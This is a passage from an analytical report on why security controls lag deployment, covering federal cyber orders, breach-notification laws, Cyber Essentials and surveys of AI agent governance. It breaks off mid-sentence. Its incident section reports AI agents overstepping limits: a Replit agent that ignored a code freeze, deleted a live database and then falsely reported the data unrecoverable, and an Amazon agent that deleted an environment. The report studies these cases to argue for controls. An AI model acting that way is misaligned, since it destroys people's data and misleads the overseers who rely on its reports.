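However, the order lets a senior agency official accept the risk of leaving a mandatory setting off, provided that the agency identifies and explains the exception to CISA. Some exceptions are bound to be sensible, but an agency short of time could also use them to avoid the work. CISA does not seem to have published the results, so nobody outside government can tell how many exceptions there are. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined three cloud security practices at four agencies and found that only one agency had fully carried out all three for two of its systems. Those practices were not the settings in the order, so this is only indirect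 evidence.

### Breach-notification laws

California's breach-notification law took effect in 2003, and every other US state later passed one. These laws require a company to tell people when it has lost their personal data, but they don't prescribe any controls. Lawmakers expect companies to protect data better to avoid embarrassment, and they expect people who are notified to protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit records.

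Because US states passed their laws in different years, *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet done so. Using identity thefts reported to the US Federal Trade Commission between 2002 and 2009, it found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. An earlier draft, with data only to 2007, had found a reduction of about 2%, according to Schneier's *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes the draft's conclusion that this effect was not statistically significant. The 6.1% estimate deserves some caution because the result changed so much when the researchers added data.

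The true effect could be larger. A national retailer that must write to customers in California may improve its security everywhere, which would also reduce theft in the states used for comparison. People who receive a letter may also be more likely to report a theft, which would make the laws look less effective than they are. But even a large fall in identity theft wouldn't show that companies had added controls, because customers could have caused it by protecting themselves.

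Kesari later used synthetic control to study which parts of these laws matter. This method compares each state that adopts a provision with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same path until then. The mix provides an estimate of what would have happened without the provision. According to the abstract reproduced in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, basic notice to consumers had little effect, but requiring companies to notify a state regulator as well reduced reported identity theft by about 10%. A regulator can ask questions and bring a case, while an individual customer usually throws the letter away. The evidence is still thin, and *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether the laws work "far from settled".

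### Cyber Essentials

The British government launched a certificate called Cyber Essentials in 2014 and requires it for some public contracts. A company must show that it has five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malicious software, and prompt updates. It answers a questionnaire for the ordinary certificate, which an assessor reviews. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, also requires an assessor to test the company's systems.

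The government's 2024 evaluation of the scheme found that about four-fifths of certified organisations were confident that the controls protected them from common attacks, but this is the opinion of people who had paid for the certificate. Officials also often cite insurance data in which organisations with the controls made 92% fewer claims. Those organisations chose to get certified, and careful firms are more likely to do so, so the controls may not account for the whole difference.

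Suppose careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year, careless firms have a 10% chance, and the certificate changes neither. If only careful firms get certified, and one-fifth of the uncertified firms are careful, the uncertified group's average is 8.2%. Certified firms would then be 88% less likely to make a claim, even though the certificate had not reduced any firm's risk.

The controls probably work when firms apply them properly. In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University tested them against about 200 known flaws on networks typical of small firms and found that they fully or partly countered nearly all the flaws. The test does not show how many firms applied the controls because of the certificate.

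When certification is compulsory, careless firms can't opt out, so self-selection can't explain a fall in incidents. St James's Place, a British wealth manager, required the small advice firms that sell its products to get Cyber Essentials Plus certification, and reported about 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. That figure is weak evidence of the size of the effect, because St James's Place had no comparison group and counted its own incidents.

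### Insurers and MFA

Insurers pay for a company's losses, so they have a reason to care about its controls, and they can charge more or refuse cover if controls are missing. For years they asked few questions, partly because a strict insurer could lose customers to a more lenient one. After heavy losses from ransomware in 2020 and 2021, many began to require multi-factor authentication (MFA), particularly for remote access and administrator accounts.

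This gave MFA a price that a finance director could see, which few controls have, and almost certainly led some companies to install it. It is harder to say how much this reduced thefts. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' security questionnaires with their later incidents and reported in 2023 that companies with MFA on all remote logins, administrators' accounts and sensitive data were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Companies that had MFA in only some of these places did not get the same benefit. Those with tools that automatically apply secure settings were more than five times less likely to suffer a successful attack. These associations have the same weakness as those in the Cyber Essentials claims data, and they depend on clients answering accurately.

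In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel its policy with International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, after a ransomware attack on the company. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor authentication (MFA) for administrators' access, but Travelers alleged that MFA protected only the firewall. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Travelers had relied on a signed form and apparently discovered the gap only after the attack.

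### Voluntary and compelled spending

Security spending may buy less protection when outside pressure encourages companies to do the minimum. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, tested this by estimating how US healthcare organisations' risk of a breach depended on their earlier spending. Investments made before any breach were associated with lower breach rates than those made in response to one, and were more cost-effective. Regulatory pressure weakened the benefit of investing early, and Kwon and Johnson concluded that voluntary investments have more impact than compelled ones.

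The investments were not assigned at random. A hospital that voluntarily spends money on security probably has managers who care about the results and would do many other things well. The difference may therefore come from the managers as much as from the freedom to choose.

Compulsory investment can still prevent more breaches overall than voluntary investment, even if it does less for each organisation. Suppose that a voluntary investment cuts a hospital's risk by 30%, but only 20% of hospitals make one. If all hospitals face the same risk, the total number of breaches falls by 6%. A rule that gets 80% of hospitals to invest reluctantly, cutting their risk by just 12%, reduces the total by almost 10%. Regulators care about the total, but a hospital deciding how to spend its own money should look at the 30% cut in its own risk.

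### Why some orders worked better

The 2021 order had a short list, a date, an outsider who could see the results, and agency staff who could be held responsible. Each addresses a reason for delay. A manager can assign an engineer one listed flaw to fix by Friday, but can't assign "improve security" that way. A date makes it harder to postpone the work each month, as the invented company's managers could. An outsider can catch people who wrongly believe, or pretend, that they have finished. Responsibility matters because, as Edwards points out, the security team often finds a flaw that only the IT team can fix.

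By contrast, the general US law on federal information security requires each agency to run a whole security programme, which outsiders evaluate every year. GAO found that evaluators rated 18 of 23 large agencies "not effective" in 2021 and 15 in 2022, according to FEDweek's *GAO Calls FISMA Implementation 'Mostly Ineffective'*. EY's *Report of Independent Auditors* gave the health department the same rating in 2025, for the sixth year in a row. These agencies didn't have a few specific tasks with dates, and an annual poor rating evidently didn't make them act urgently. Similarly, GSA could postpone its own deadlines for acting on the auditors' advice about its bot programme.

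Section 404 fits this pattern less well. It covers all of a company's financial controls rather than a short list, yet it had measurable effects. It made up for its breadth by requiring an independent auditor and making executives personally sign for the accounts, at a cost that small companies found hard to bear. A short list may therefore not be necessary for results, but it may make them cheaper to achieve.

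On 25 September 2025, CISA issued an emergency order about two flaws in Cisco firewalls that attackers were already using. It gave federal agencies about a day to update most devices and required them to report back. Even with such a short list and firm deadline, some devices stayed vulnerable. Help Net Security's *“Patched” but still exposed* reported that in November CISA found agencies had marked some devices as "patched" when they were running a version that was still vulnerable, and that attackers were exploiting those versions inside federal agencies. The cause was probably mainly error rather than deceit, since CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* describes multiple organisations that believed they had applied the necessary updates but had not reached the minimum version.

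An order can have all four features on paper and still fail if the outside checker measures what people report rather than the state of the system. The extreme haste may also have made the mistake more likely. CISA found it several weeks later, using version numbers that the agencies' reports evidently included.

Agencies can also make outside measurement difficult. IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) reports that many had blocked the internet addresses CISA scans from, perhaps because their security tools treated the scans as attacks. The 2026 order requires agencies to allow the scans and to confirm every quarter which of their addresses face the internet. Scans from outside still can't reach most internal systems, so CISA depends on the agencies' own tools for those. Officials at seven agencies told GAO that staff had to correct errors in the tools'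 data by hand.

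## How far has the deployment of AI agents outrun controls?

CISA can check federal agencies' reports against its own scans, but outsiders have no similar way to check how many AI agents a company runs or who supervises them. Most of the public evidence therefore comes from surveys, many paid for by companies that sell products to address the problem. In two surveys published between August and October 2026, about half of respondents said their organisations could not reliably list their agents or trace everything the agents did. Estimates of how many organisations use agents at all vary much more.

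### How many organisations use agents?

The highest figure comes from OutSystems' *Agentic AI Goes Mainstream in the Enterprise* (2026). The company, which sells a platform for building software and agents, surveyed 1,900 IT leaders, and 96% said their organisations used agents "in some capacity", which would include an experiment by a single team.

People also disagree about what an agent is. The survey question in Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) describes agents as systems that make decisions and act without human intervention, but gives Microsoft Copilot as an example. Many people use Copilot only to draft emails or summarise meetings.

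Datadog's telemetry gives a much lower figure. In September 2026, just over one in five of its customers used AI models hosted by the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. This isn't a count of agents either, because it includes companies that use a model only to sort customer reviews and misses those that buy access directly from an AI developer or use agents built into their office software. The trend is more informative because Datadog used the same measure in both years. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the share rose from 13% to 21% at Amazon, from 17% to 23% at Google and from 11% to 16% at Microsoft.

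Official statistics are a useful check on these figures, although they cover AI in general, not just agents. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026 (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*). Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the bureau's data, shows that it had reached 24.6% by early October. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, calculated a recent average of 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees.

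An organisation that uses an agent is using AI, so these percentages should be upper limits for agent use among US firms. They could still be too low if respondents don't know what their colleagues are doing. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses. During the period covered, 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without the firm formally adopting it. Only about 10% of the businesses approached responded, which adds to the uncertainty.

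| Source | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OutSystems | 1,900 IT leaders worldwide | Agents "in some capacity" | 96% |
| Datadog | Its own customers | AI models hosted by a large cloud provider | Just over 20% |
| Kent Applied, from Census data | US businesses with employees | Any AI in the past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Willison, from Census data | US firms with 250 or more employees | Any AI in the past two weeks | 40.7% |

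The 96% and the 24.6% could both be accurate. Most US businesses are small and few have an IT leader, so OutSystems surveyed a very different group. Counting firms equally also understates how many people work where AI is in use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that the 18% rate of AI use rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of staff, and is 60–70% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services.

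How a question is worded can change even an official figure considerably. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". About 9% of firms said yes in mid-2025, judging by a note from the Federal Reserve (2026), and 17.3% said yes when the bureau first asked about any business function. Some of that increase may be real growth. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. That figure is probably higher because the survey asked a different question of a different mix of firms. Nine in ten of those executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, so much of this use may be light.

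### Five surveys of governance

Several widely quoted figures on the control gap come from five surveys. Deloitte published its survey in *State of AI in the Enterprise* (January 2026), IBM in *Redefining the tech leader’s mandate* (2026), and AvePoint, with Osterman Research, in *The State of AI 2026* (2026). The research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) wrote *Agents Without Guardrails* for the security vendor Cequence. The security vendor Illumio published the most recent survey in October 2026. *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026) and *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) report its results.

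| Survey | What the sponsor sells | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Consulting | 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, all involved in AI programmes | A mature governance model for agents | 21% |
| IBM | AI, cloud services and consulting | 2,000 senior technology executives, mainly at large organisations | AI adoption is outpacing governance | 77% |
| AvePoint | Data governance software | 750 people responsible for data, security or AI | At least one security breach due to agents in a year | 88.4% |
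| EMA for Cequence | Protection for applications and agents | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with 1,000 or more staff, deploying or evaluating agents | An agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access | 65% |
| Illumio, in Lagonsin and Zorz | Software that limits connections between systems | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets | AI makes decisions that needed human approval a year ago | 70% |
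| | | | Able to see and audit every action an agent takes | 49% |

Deloitte's 21% is low partly because "mature" covers several controls at once, so it doesn't mean that the other four in five companies have no controls. Deloitte's examples are clear limits on what agents may decide, real-time monitoring, and records of the full chain of an agent's actions. If 60% of companies had each of these three controls, independently of the others, only about 22% would have all three. Companies with one control probably tend to have the others, in which case the 21% would imply that fewer than 60% have each one.

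IBM's 77% figure measures opinion about AI adoption in general, so an executive whose company supervises its agents well might still agree that governance is falling behind.

The 70% of respondents in the Illumio survey were reporting a change since the previous year, so a summary of Zorz's article overstates the result when it describes them as organisations that "let agents act without human sign-off". A company that has stopped requiring approval for $10 refunds could truthfully say yes, even if people still approve everything important. Lagonsin also reports that 56% of respondents would accept more cyber risk than a year earlier, and that 47% of this group let AI act autonomously in live systems. That is 26% of all respondents, plus an unknown number of those outside the group.

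Sponsors may also influence the questions. Aembit, which sells access controls for software, paid for a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals and helped write the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, disclosed this in *More than two-thirds of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agent from human*.

Only 12.4% of companies said they had a policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems, according to data collected by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, and reported in Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI*. The foundation was interested in what outsiders can learn about a company, so some of the others may have such a policy without disclosing it.

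### Which controls are missing

Questions about one specific control are more useful than questions about maturity, because respondents have less room for interpretation. The EMA survey asked several. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports these results:

- **Listing:** 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents.
- **Limiting:** 33% gave agents only the access their tasks required, and 34% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted.
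- **Recording:** 46% could not easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days.
- **Stopping:** 32% could detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes by automatic means, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work.
- **Removing:** organisations had paused or discontinued about 30% of their pilots, and many of these agents kept their credentials.

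EMA's survey had 202 respondents, so each percentage would have a margin of error of up to seven points even if EMA had chosen them at random. But Illumio's much larger survey had a similar result for recording, with 51% of respondents unable to audit every action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a survey paid for by the security vendor Token Security, supports the finding on removal, as only 21% of its respondents had a formal process for retiring agents.

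Splunk, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,050 IT operations staff and engineers, and 38% said that nobody in their organisation had clear responsibility for monitoring AI (Palmer, 2026, *AI Agent Adoption Creates Risk as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace*).

Nearly all these figures count organisations, so they don't measure the share of systems that lack controls. A company that can trace 95% of its agents' actions gives the same answer as one that can trace none. The Cloud Security Alliance did ask about shares in a survey for the security vendor Zenity, and found that only 15% of organisations could name an owner for more than three-quarters of their agents.

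The surveys also show some caution. In AvePoint's survey, 86% of organisations had delayed deploying agents because of concerns about data, by an average of almost six months. Only 13% of organisations in the Token Security survey let agents work fully autonomously, while 53% allowed it for low-risk tasks and had people review the riskier ones. Yet 62% of Illumio's respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards. Both findings can be true, because a company can delay a launch by six months and still launch before its safeguards are ready.

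### Why incident rates range from half to 98%

The Cloud Security Alliance published two surveys five days apart in April 2026. The survey for Token Security found that 65% of organisations had had an incident involving an agent in the past year. *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), the survey for Zenity, found that nearly half had. A survey by Economist Enterprise, supported by the data security vendor Rubrik, found that 98% had had a disruptive incident, according to a release carried by the news agency AAP. All of its more than 800 respondents already ran agents in live systems, whereas EMA also included organisations that were only evaluating them.

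The surveys also count different events. Illumio found that 76% had experienced a security issue or warning sign, but the most common type was an AI recommendation that would have created a risk if someone had followed it. AvePoint's list of breaches includes logs too poor to support an investigation, which are a missing control, not a breach. EMA's 65% combines the 29% of organisations that suffered a measurable impact with the 36% that caught the problem before it had one, according to TechInformed. In the second group, a safeguard or an alert employee evidently prevented the impact.

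A yes-or-no question also makes organisations with many agents look worse. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of causing an incident in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident is then 10% for a company with 10 agents, 63% for one with 100 and over 99% for one with 500, even though all three supervise their agents equally well. The question will become less useful as companies deploy more agents, because almost all of them will answer yes.

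IBM asked for the number of incidents, which avoids this problem. The average was 54 in a year, counting any unintended or harmful event that a person had to correct. About nine of the 54 took more than four hours to contain. Respondents expected to have an average of 1,661 agents by 2027, which IBM calls a 38% increase, so they had about 1,200 at the time. That is between four and five incidents a year per 100 agents. The rate is approximate because companies probably had fewer agents earlier in the year and may not have noticed every incident. IBM also gives growth rates of 60% to 87% for individual regions, which can't be reconciled with 38% unless it calculated them differently.

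### Confidence and experience

AvePoint asked respondents how confident they were that they could prevent unauthorised access to data. Of those who were "very confident", 72% had experienced at least one AI-related incident of unauthorised access in the past year, compared with 62% of those who were "extremely confident".

AvePoint's data don't show that confidence is itself a sign of risk, though the company suggests it may be. The most confident group had fewer incidents than the next most confident, and AvePoint doesn't give an incident rate for people with little confidence. Some respondents may also have become confident because they had an incident and fixed the cause. The result does show that a confident answer is poor evidence that a company has kept its data safe.

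Other surveys show the same weakness when answers to general questions are compared with answers to specific ones. In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents claimed to have visibility into how AI reaches their data and systems, but only 49% could audit every action, so at least 35% claimed visibility without that ability. In EMA's survey, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited access that way, so at least 61% were confident without having the control that would justify it.

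In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see their agents, yet 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. At least half must therefore be in both groups. These answers don't necessarily show misplaced confidence, because a company that searches properly will find more unknown agents and may then have good reason to feel confident.

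An auditor could test these claims by choosing 20 agents at random and, for each one, asking for a month of records, the owner's name and a demonstration of how to stop the agent.

### Agents that did damage with permission

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then wrongly reported that the data was unrecoverable.

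Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and wrote that this should never have been possible. The freeze was only an instruction, with no control to enforce it, and the agent still had the access needed to break it. Replit responded by automatically separating test databases from live ones and by working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

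Amazon had a similar problem in December 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system, and that the agent deleted and recreated the whole environment, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied publicly that the interruption affected only a tool for viewing cloud spending, and only in one region. It blamed misconfigured access controls rather than AI, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand.

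Amazon is right that an employee with the same access could have done the same damage, but by its own account the access was broader than intended, so a control was missing. Amazon later required a colleague's review for access to live systems, which suggests that a second person's approval had also been missing.

Less is public about a case at Meta in March 2026. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can't stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* reports that an agent passed every identity check and still exposed sensitive data to employees who were not authorised to see it. Identity checks establish which agent is acting, but organisations also need to limit what it can disclose and to whom. Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee good supervision. One AI developer had gaps in its monitoring of its own agents and has since extended the coverage.

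The public learned about the Replit incident from a customer's post and the Amazon incident from a newspaper investigation. Most incidents probably never become public this way. In EMA's survey, only seven of the 202 organisations said they usually first heard of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner.

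## Which earlier patterns carry over to AI agents?

Few agent incidents become public, so organisations have to judge the risks partly from experience with earlier technologies. Some of that experience applies directly, since customers of AI services leave long-lived keys in place and unused agents keep their access. Staff also use chatbots without approval, but it is less clear how often they deploy agents that way. But agents differ from spreadsheets, subscriptions and bots, mainly because they choose their own steps and can build further tools.

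### Use without approval

Staff built their own spreadsheets and took out their own subscriptions when that was quicker than waiting for the IT department. If the same motives apply now, people are probably using AI tools without approval wherever these are cheap and easy to get. Some will probably continue even after their employer provides an approved tool.

In *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) examined shadow AI, the use of AI tools for work without the organisation's knowledge or approval. Between December 2025 and April 2026 they interviewed 32 people, mostly senior managers, at 27 Australian organisations that provide communications, energy or water. These operators of critical infrastructure have strict legal duties to manage risk, yet interviewees at 26 of the 27 described shadow AI as widespread. One interviewee estimated that "close to 80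 or 90% of people" used it, and another admitted using it to prepare a technical report.

The reasons resembled those found in research on shadow IT. Public chatbots were free or cheap, while approved tools arrived late or did less. One interviewee worked in five-year planning cycles, which are far too slow for this technology. Employees kept using public chatbots after their employers introduced approved tools, most often Microsoft Copilot.

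The only organisation that reported no shadow AI credited its early decision to block unapproved tools. This is weak evidence for bans because it is a single case, and staff may have switched to their own phones, where the organisation couldn't see their AI use. Several other interviewees gave this risk as a reason not to block tools.

None of the 27 organisations reported unapproved agents. "It's just chat", one interviewee said. Operators of critical infrastructure are cautious, and at least one had switched off agent features in its approved tools, so agents may have been rare. But interviewees may also have missed some, because an agent on a laptop runs commands and connects to the internet much as ordinary programming tools do. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) built a detector for unapproved agents on Windows computers and tested it on simulated ones. When an agent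 ran only intermittently, the detector spotted it in about one scan in three.

By contrast, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security staff for Token Security, 82% had discovered unknown agents, and half of that group had done so more than once. They found the agents most often in internal automation and scripts, and in customised assistants on AI platforms. However, a department head may still have approved an agent that the security team didn't know about. Token Security sells tools for finding agents and helped write the survey questions.

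Organisations can also skip approval for AI they know about. Auditors at the US Department of Agriculture identified 82 uses of AI, 73 of which lacked authorisation to operate, Executive Gov reported in May 2026. The department's inspector general attributes shadow AI mainly to poor inventories (USDA OIG, 2026). The audit covered AI in general, so it doesn't show how many of the 73 were agents.

The earlier pattern therefore holds for chatbots. It will probably hold for agents too as they become equally easy to start, but so far the best independent study has not found it among agents, and most of the evidence that it already does hold comes from vendors.

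### Keys left in place

Many cloud customers kept the default storage settings, so customers of AI services will probably keep the default login method, even if it is a long-lived key. Datadog examined its customers' settings for three AI services in September 2026.

| AI service | Share of organisations using the service | What Datadog counted |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure's AI service | 97% | Left automatically created long-lived keys usable |
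| Google's Gemini | Nearly half | Used long-lived Gemini keys |
| Amazon Bedrock | 17% | Used keys made specifically for Bedrock |

These figures measure different things, so they don't show which of the three groups of customers is most careful. The Azure figure includes companies that never switched off the automatic keys, even if all their programs use temporary credentials. The Gemini figure counts only organisations that use a key, and the Bedrock figure counts only those that use one type of key. Programs can also reach Bedrock with an ordinary Amazon access key, so more than 17% of Bedrock's users may depend on long-lived keys of some kind.

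The 97% is still strong evidence that customers keep the default, but it doesn't show how many would have created keys if Azure had not done it for them. The lower figure at Amazon suggests that many would not have, but the comparison is weak because Datadog counted different things for the two providers.

A stolen key to an AI service lets a criminal run up the owner's bill or sell the access to others, but it doesn't necessarily expose the company's files. The keys an agent uses to reach other programs may be more dangerous, and many of these are long-lived too. Agents often reach other programs through MCP servers, small connector programs that follow the Model Context Protocol standard. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers that found 53% relied on fixed keys or personal tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

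Whoever writes a connector in effect sets a default for everyone who installs it. If the connector accepts only a fixed key, a careful customer has to find another or rewrite it. People also publish these keys by accident. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 keys and other secrets in the configuration files of MCP servers, 2,117 of them valid.

### Agents that nobody uses

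At GSA, people kept access to retired bots for months because nobody had planned what to do when a bot was retired. Agents will probably leave more unused access behind, because an employee can create one in minutes and forget about it by the next day.

Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* examined agentic chatbots among the company's customers. It uses the term for customised versions of products such as ChatGPT or Copilot that are connected to company systems or data. It found that 65.4% had not been used since their creation but still had active access. In Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* (2026), Token Security's chief executive, Itamar Apelblat, compared these unused chatbots with orphaned service accounts, which are program accounts that stay open after their owners have gone.

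An unused chatbot can still be a risk because other people may be able to open it. Everyone in the organisation could use 28.8% of the agentic chatbots, and whoever uses one can draw on the access its creator gave it. For example, if a sales manager connects a chatbot to the customer database with an administrator's key and shares it with the sales department, everyone in the department can draw on the administrator's access.

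Token Security gives no sample size, and it sells a product for this problem. Its figure also includes any chatbots that someone created the day before the count and intended to use. The result is plausible, but it doesn't show how much dangerous access these chatbots hold, since some may be able to read only a single folder.

The Cloud Security Alliance reports that, in the survey for Token Security, 68% of organisations reviewed their agents' permissions and 59% clearly documented what each agent was for, but only 19% were highly confident that they fully retired agents. GSA similarly improved its procedures for new bots faster than its removal of old access.

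Microsoft warns that an agent becomes orphaned when its owner leaves or changes jobs. Administrators can assign a new owner and, according to a Microsoft notice, can also transfer many ownerless agents to managers at once. Reassignment gives each agent an owner but doesn't establish whether anyone still needs it.

The connectors change quickly as well. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) repeatedly checked MCP servers that run on other people's computers, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. If a company gave one of these servers a key, the key may still work after the server stops working, when the company has less reason to remember it.

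Agents that run on an employee's computer are a partial exception. They made up 68.6% of the agents Token Security found, and they usually work through the employee's login. When the employee leaves and the company closes the account, the agent loses that access, whereas a bot with its own account would keep running. But any separate keys the employee saved for the agent would still work, and they may be hard to find because each of these agents had more than ten configuration files on average.

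### Steps chosen during the task

The table compares a typical agent with typical examples of earlier technologies.

| | Staff-built spreadsheet | SaaS application | RPA bot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the steps | Its author, in formulas | The vendor, in code | Its developer, in a script | A language model, during the task |
| Whose access it uses | The person who opens it | Its users' accounts, plus any tokens they approve | An employee's login or its own account | An employee's login, its own account or a stored key |
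| How it usually arrives | Staff build it | Someone signs up or buys it | The organisation commissions it | Any of these, or as a new feature of existing software |
| Whether it can build new tools | No | Only as the vendor designed | Only if the script includes the steps | Yes, if it can write and run code |

A developer who writes a bot to copy invoices knows which screens it will open and can limit its access to those. An agent may need different access for each request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent is worse than an ordinary service account because it chooses actions in response to inputs its developer never saw. An agent can also pass work to other agents. If they share its account, each of them gets all of the account's permissions, including ones it doesn't need for its part of the work.

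Restricting access also reduces an agent's usefulness more than a bot's. A bot that never uses the personnel files works just as well without access to them, but a general-purpose assistant becomes less useful with every system it can't reach. Its owner therefore has a reason to give it too much access.

Bots and agents may also fail in different ways. If a supplier redesigns its website, a bot may stop until somebody repairs it, while an agent may find another route to the same result. That is usually an advantage, but the stopped bot at least alerts someone that its task has changed, whereas the agent may carry on with a version nobody has reviewed.

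Organisations have only partly adapted to this. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 38% of respondents said a person must approve any action outside an agent's scope. 24% said they require a log of such actions, which helps with a later investigation but doesn't stop an action such as a payment. Only 11% block these actions automatically.

Some problems that seem new with AI agents existed before them. Token Security points out that other systems' logs record a local agent's actions as the employee's own. GSA's attended bots already posed this problem because they signed in as their custodians.

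### Agents inside approved software

A purchasing office reviews a product when the company buys it. If the vendor adds an agent two years later, the product's name in the inventory stays the same, and there may be no new purchase to trigger a review.

Interviewees in the Australian study had seen this with AI features in general. One said vendors were "effectively turning [features] on", and another said the mention of AI might be "embedded in small text" in an update. Vendors could also replace the model behind a feature without telling customers. Security teams then had to assess a feature that staff were already trying out.

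Such a feature can expose information without breaking any access rule. One interviewee described AI-generated analysis that revealed a colleague's pay, although nobody had gained access to a file they weren't allowed to see. The employee might have worked this out before by combining several documents, but few people would have taken the trouble. Old, overly generous permissions therefore matter more once an AI tool can search everything a person can open.

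Vendors also make it easy for customers to deploy agents widely. Microsoft lets administrators install its agents for many users at once "to accelerate adoption". The customer makes this decision, so its IT department at least knows about the agents. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 40% of respondents said unknown agents commonly appeared in subscription software with built-in automation.

SaaS vendors have always added features to products that customers had already approved. But an agent is a bigger change than a new type of chart, because it can act on the data as well as display it.

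### Orders to use AI

Shadow IT often spread against managers' wishes, but many managers now demand that staff use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Shopify made using AI effectively a "fundamental expectation" of every employee, and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Some Australian interviewees said that staff took executives' enthusiasm as permission to experiment. RPA also had official backing, so management support for automation isn't entirely new.

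In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. According to a study by He and colleagues, the company measured output by the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, it accepted per engineer each month. Repenning and Sterman's research on factories suggests that this kind of pressure could lead people to skip checks, with the harm appearing only later.

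He and colleagues analysed records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. The order itself had little immediate effect. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with further use. By comparing developers with colleagues in the same month, the researchers estimated that individual use had raised output by a factor of about 1.5. They couldn't tell how much of the remaining increase came from AI.

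Quality did not fall on the available measures. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and there was no sign that AI-written changes needed more bug fixes in the following two weeks. This is evidence against the assumption that rapid, compulsory adoption does harm.

People did review a smaller share of the work. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one other person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. If the 89% applied in early 2025, then 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review at that time. By April 2026, those 100 had become 310, of which about 99 had no human review, a ninefold increase.

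Whether this is a control gap depends on what the company needs. If AI reviewers catch the faults that people would have caught, the company has replaced one control with another. But if they miss some kinds of fault, the company may not find out for a while. A count of reversed changes doesn't include undiscovered security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to quality, and any harm may also take longer than ten months to appear.

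The company was an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of recent code. An agent's mistakes are also easier to catch and undo in software development than when it sends a confidential email, because programmers can test a change before release and often reverse it afterwards.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. But at the company He and colleagues studied, review had declined for all changes, and AI-written changes were about as likely to get human review as other changes by the same developer in the same month.

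### Tools that build tools

A spreadsheet doesn't create other spreadsheets, but an agent can write a script, schedule it to run every night and connect it to a new service. Some of these creations may call a language model themselves and create more. Canale and Soulis use a simple model to work out when this would make unapproved technology multiply. Its variables are:

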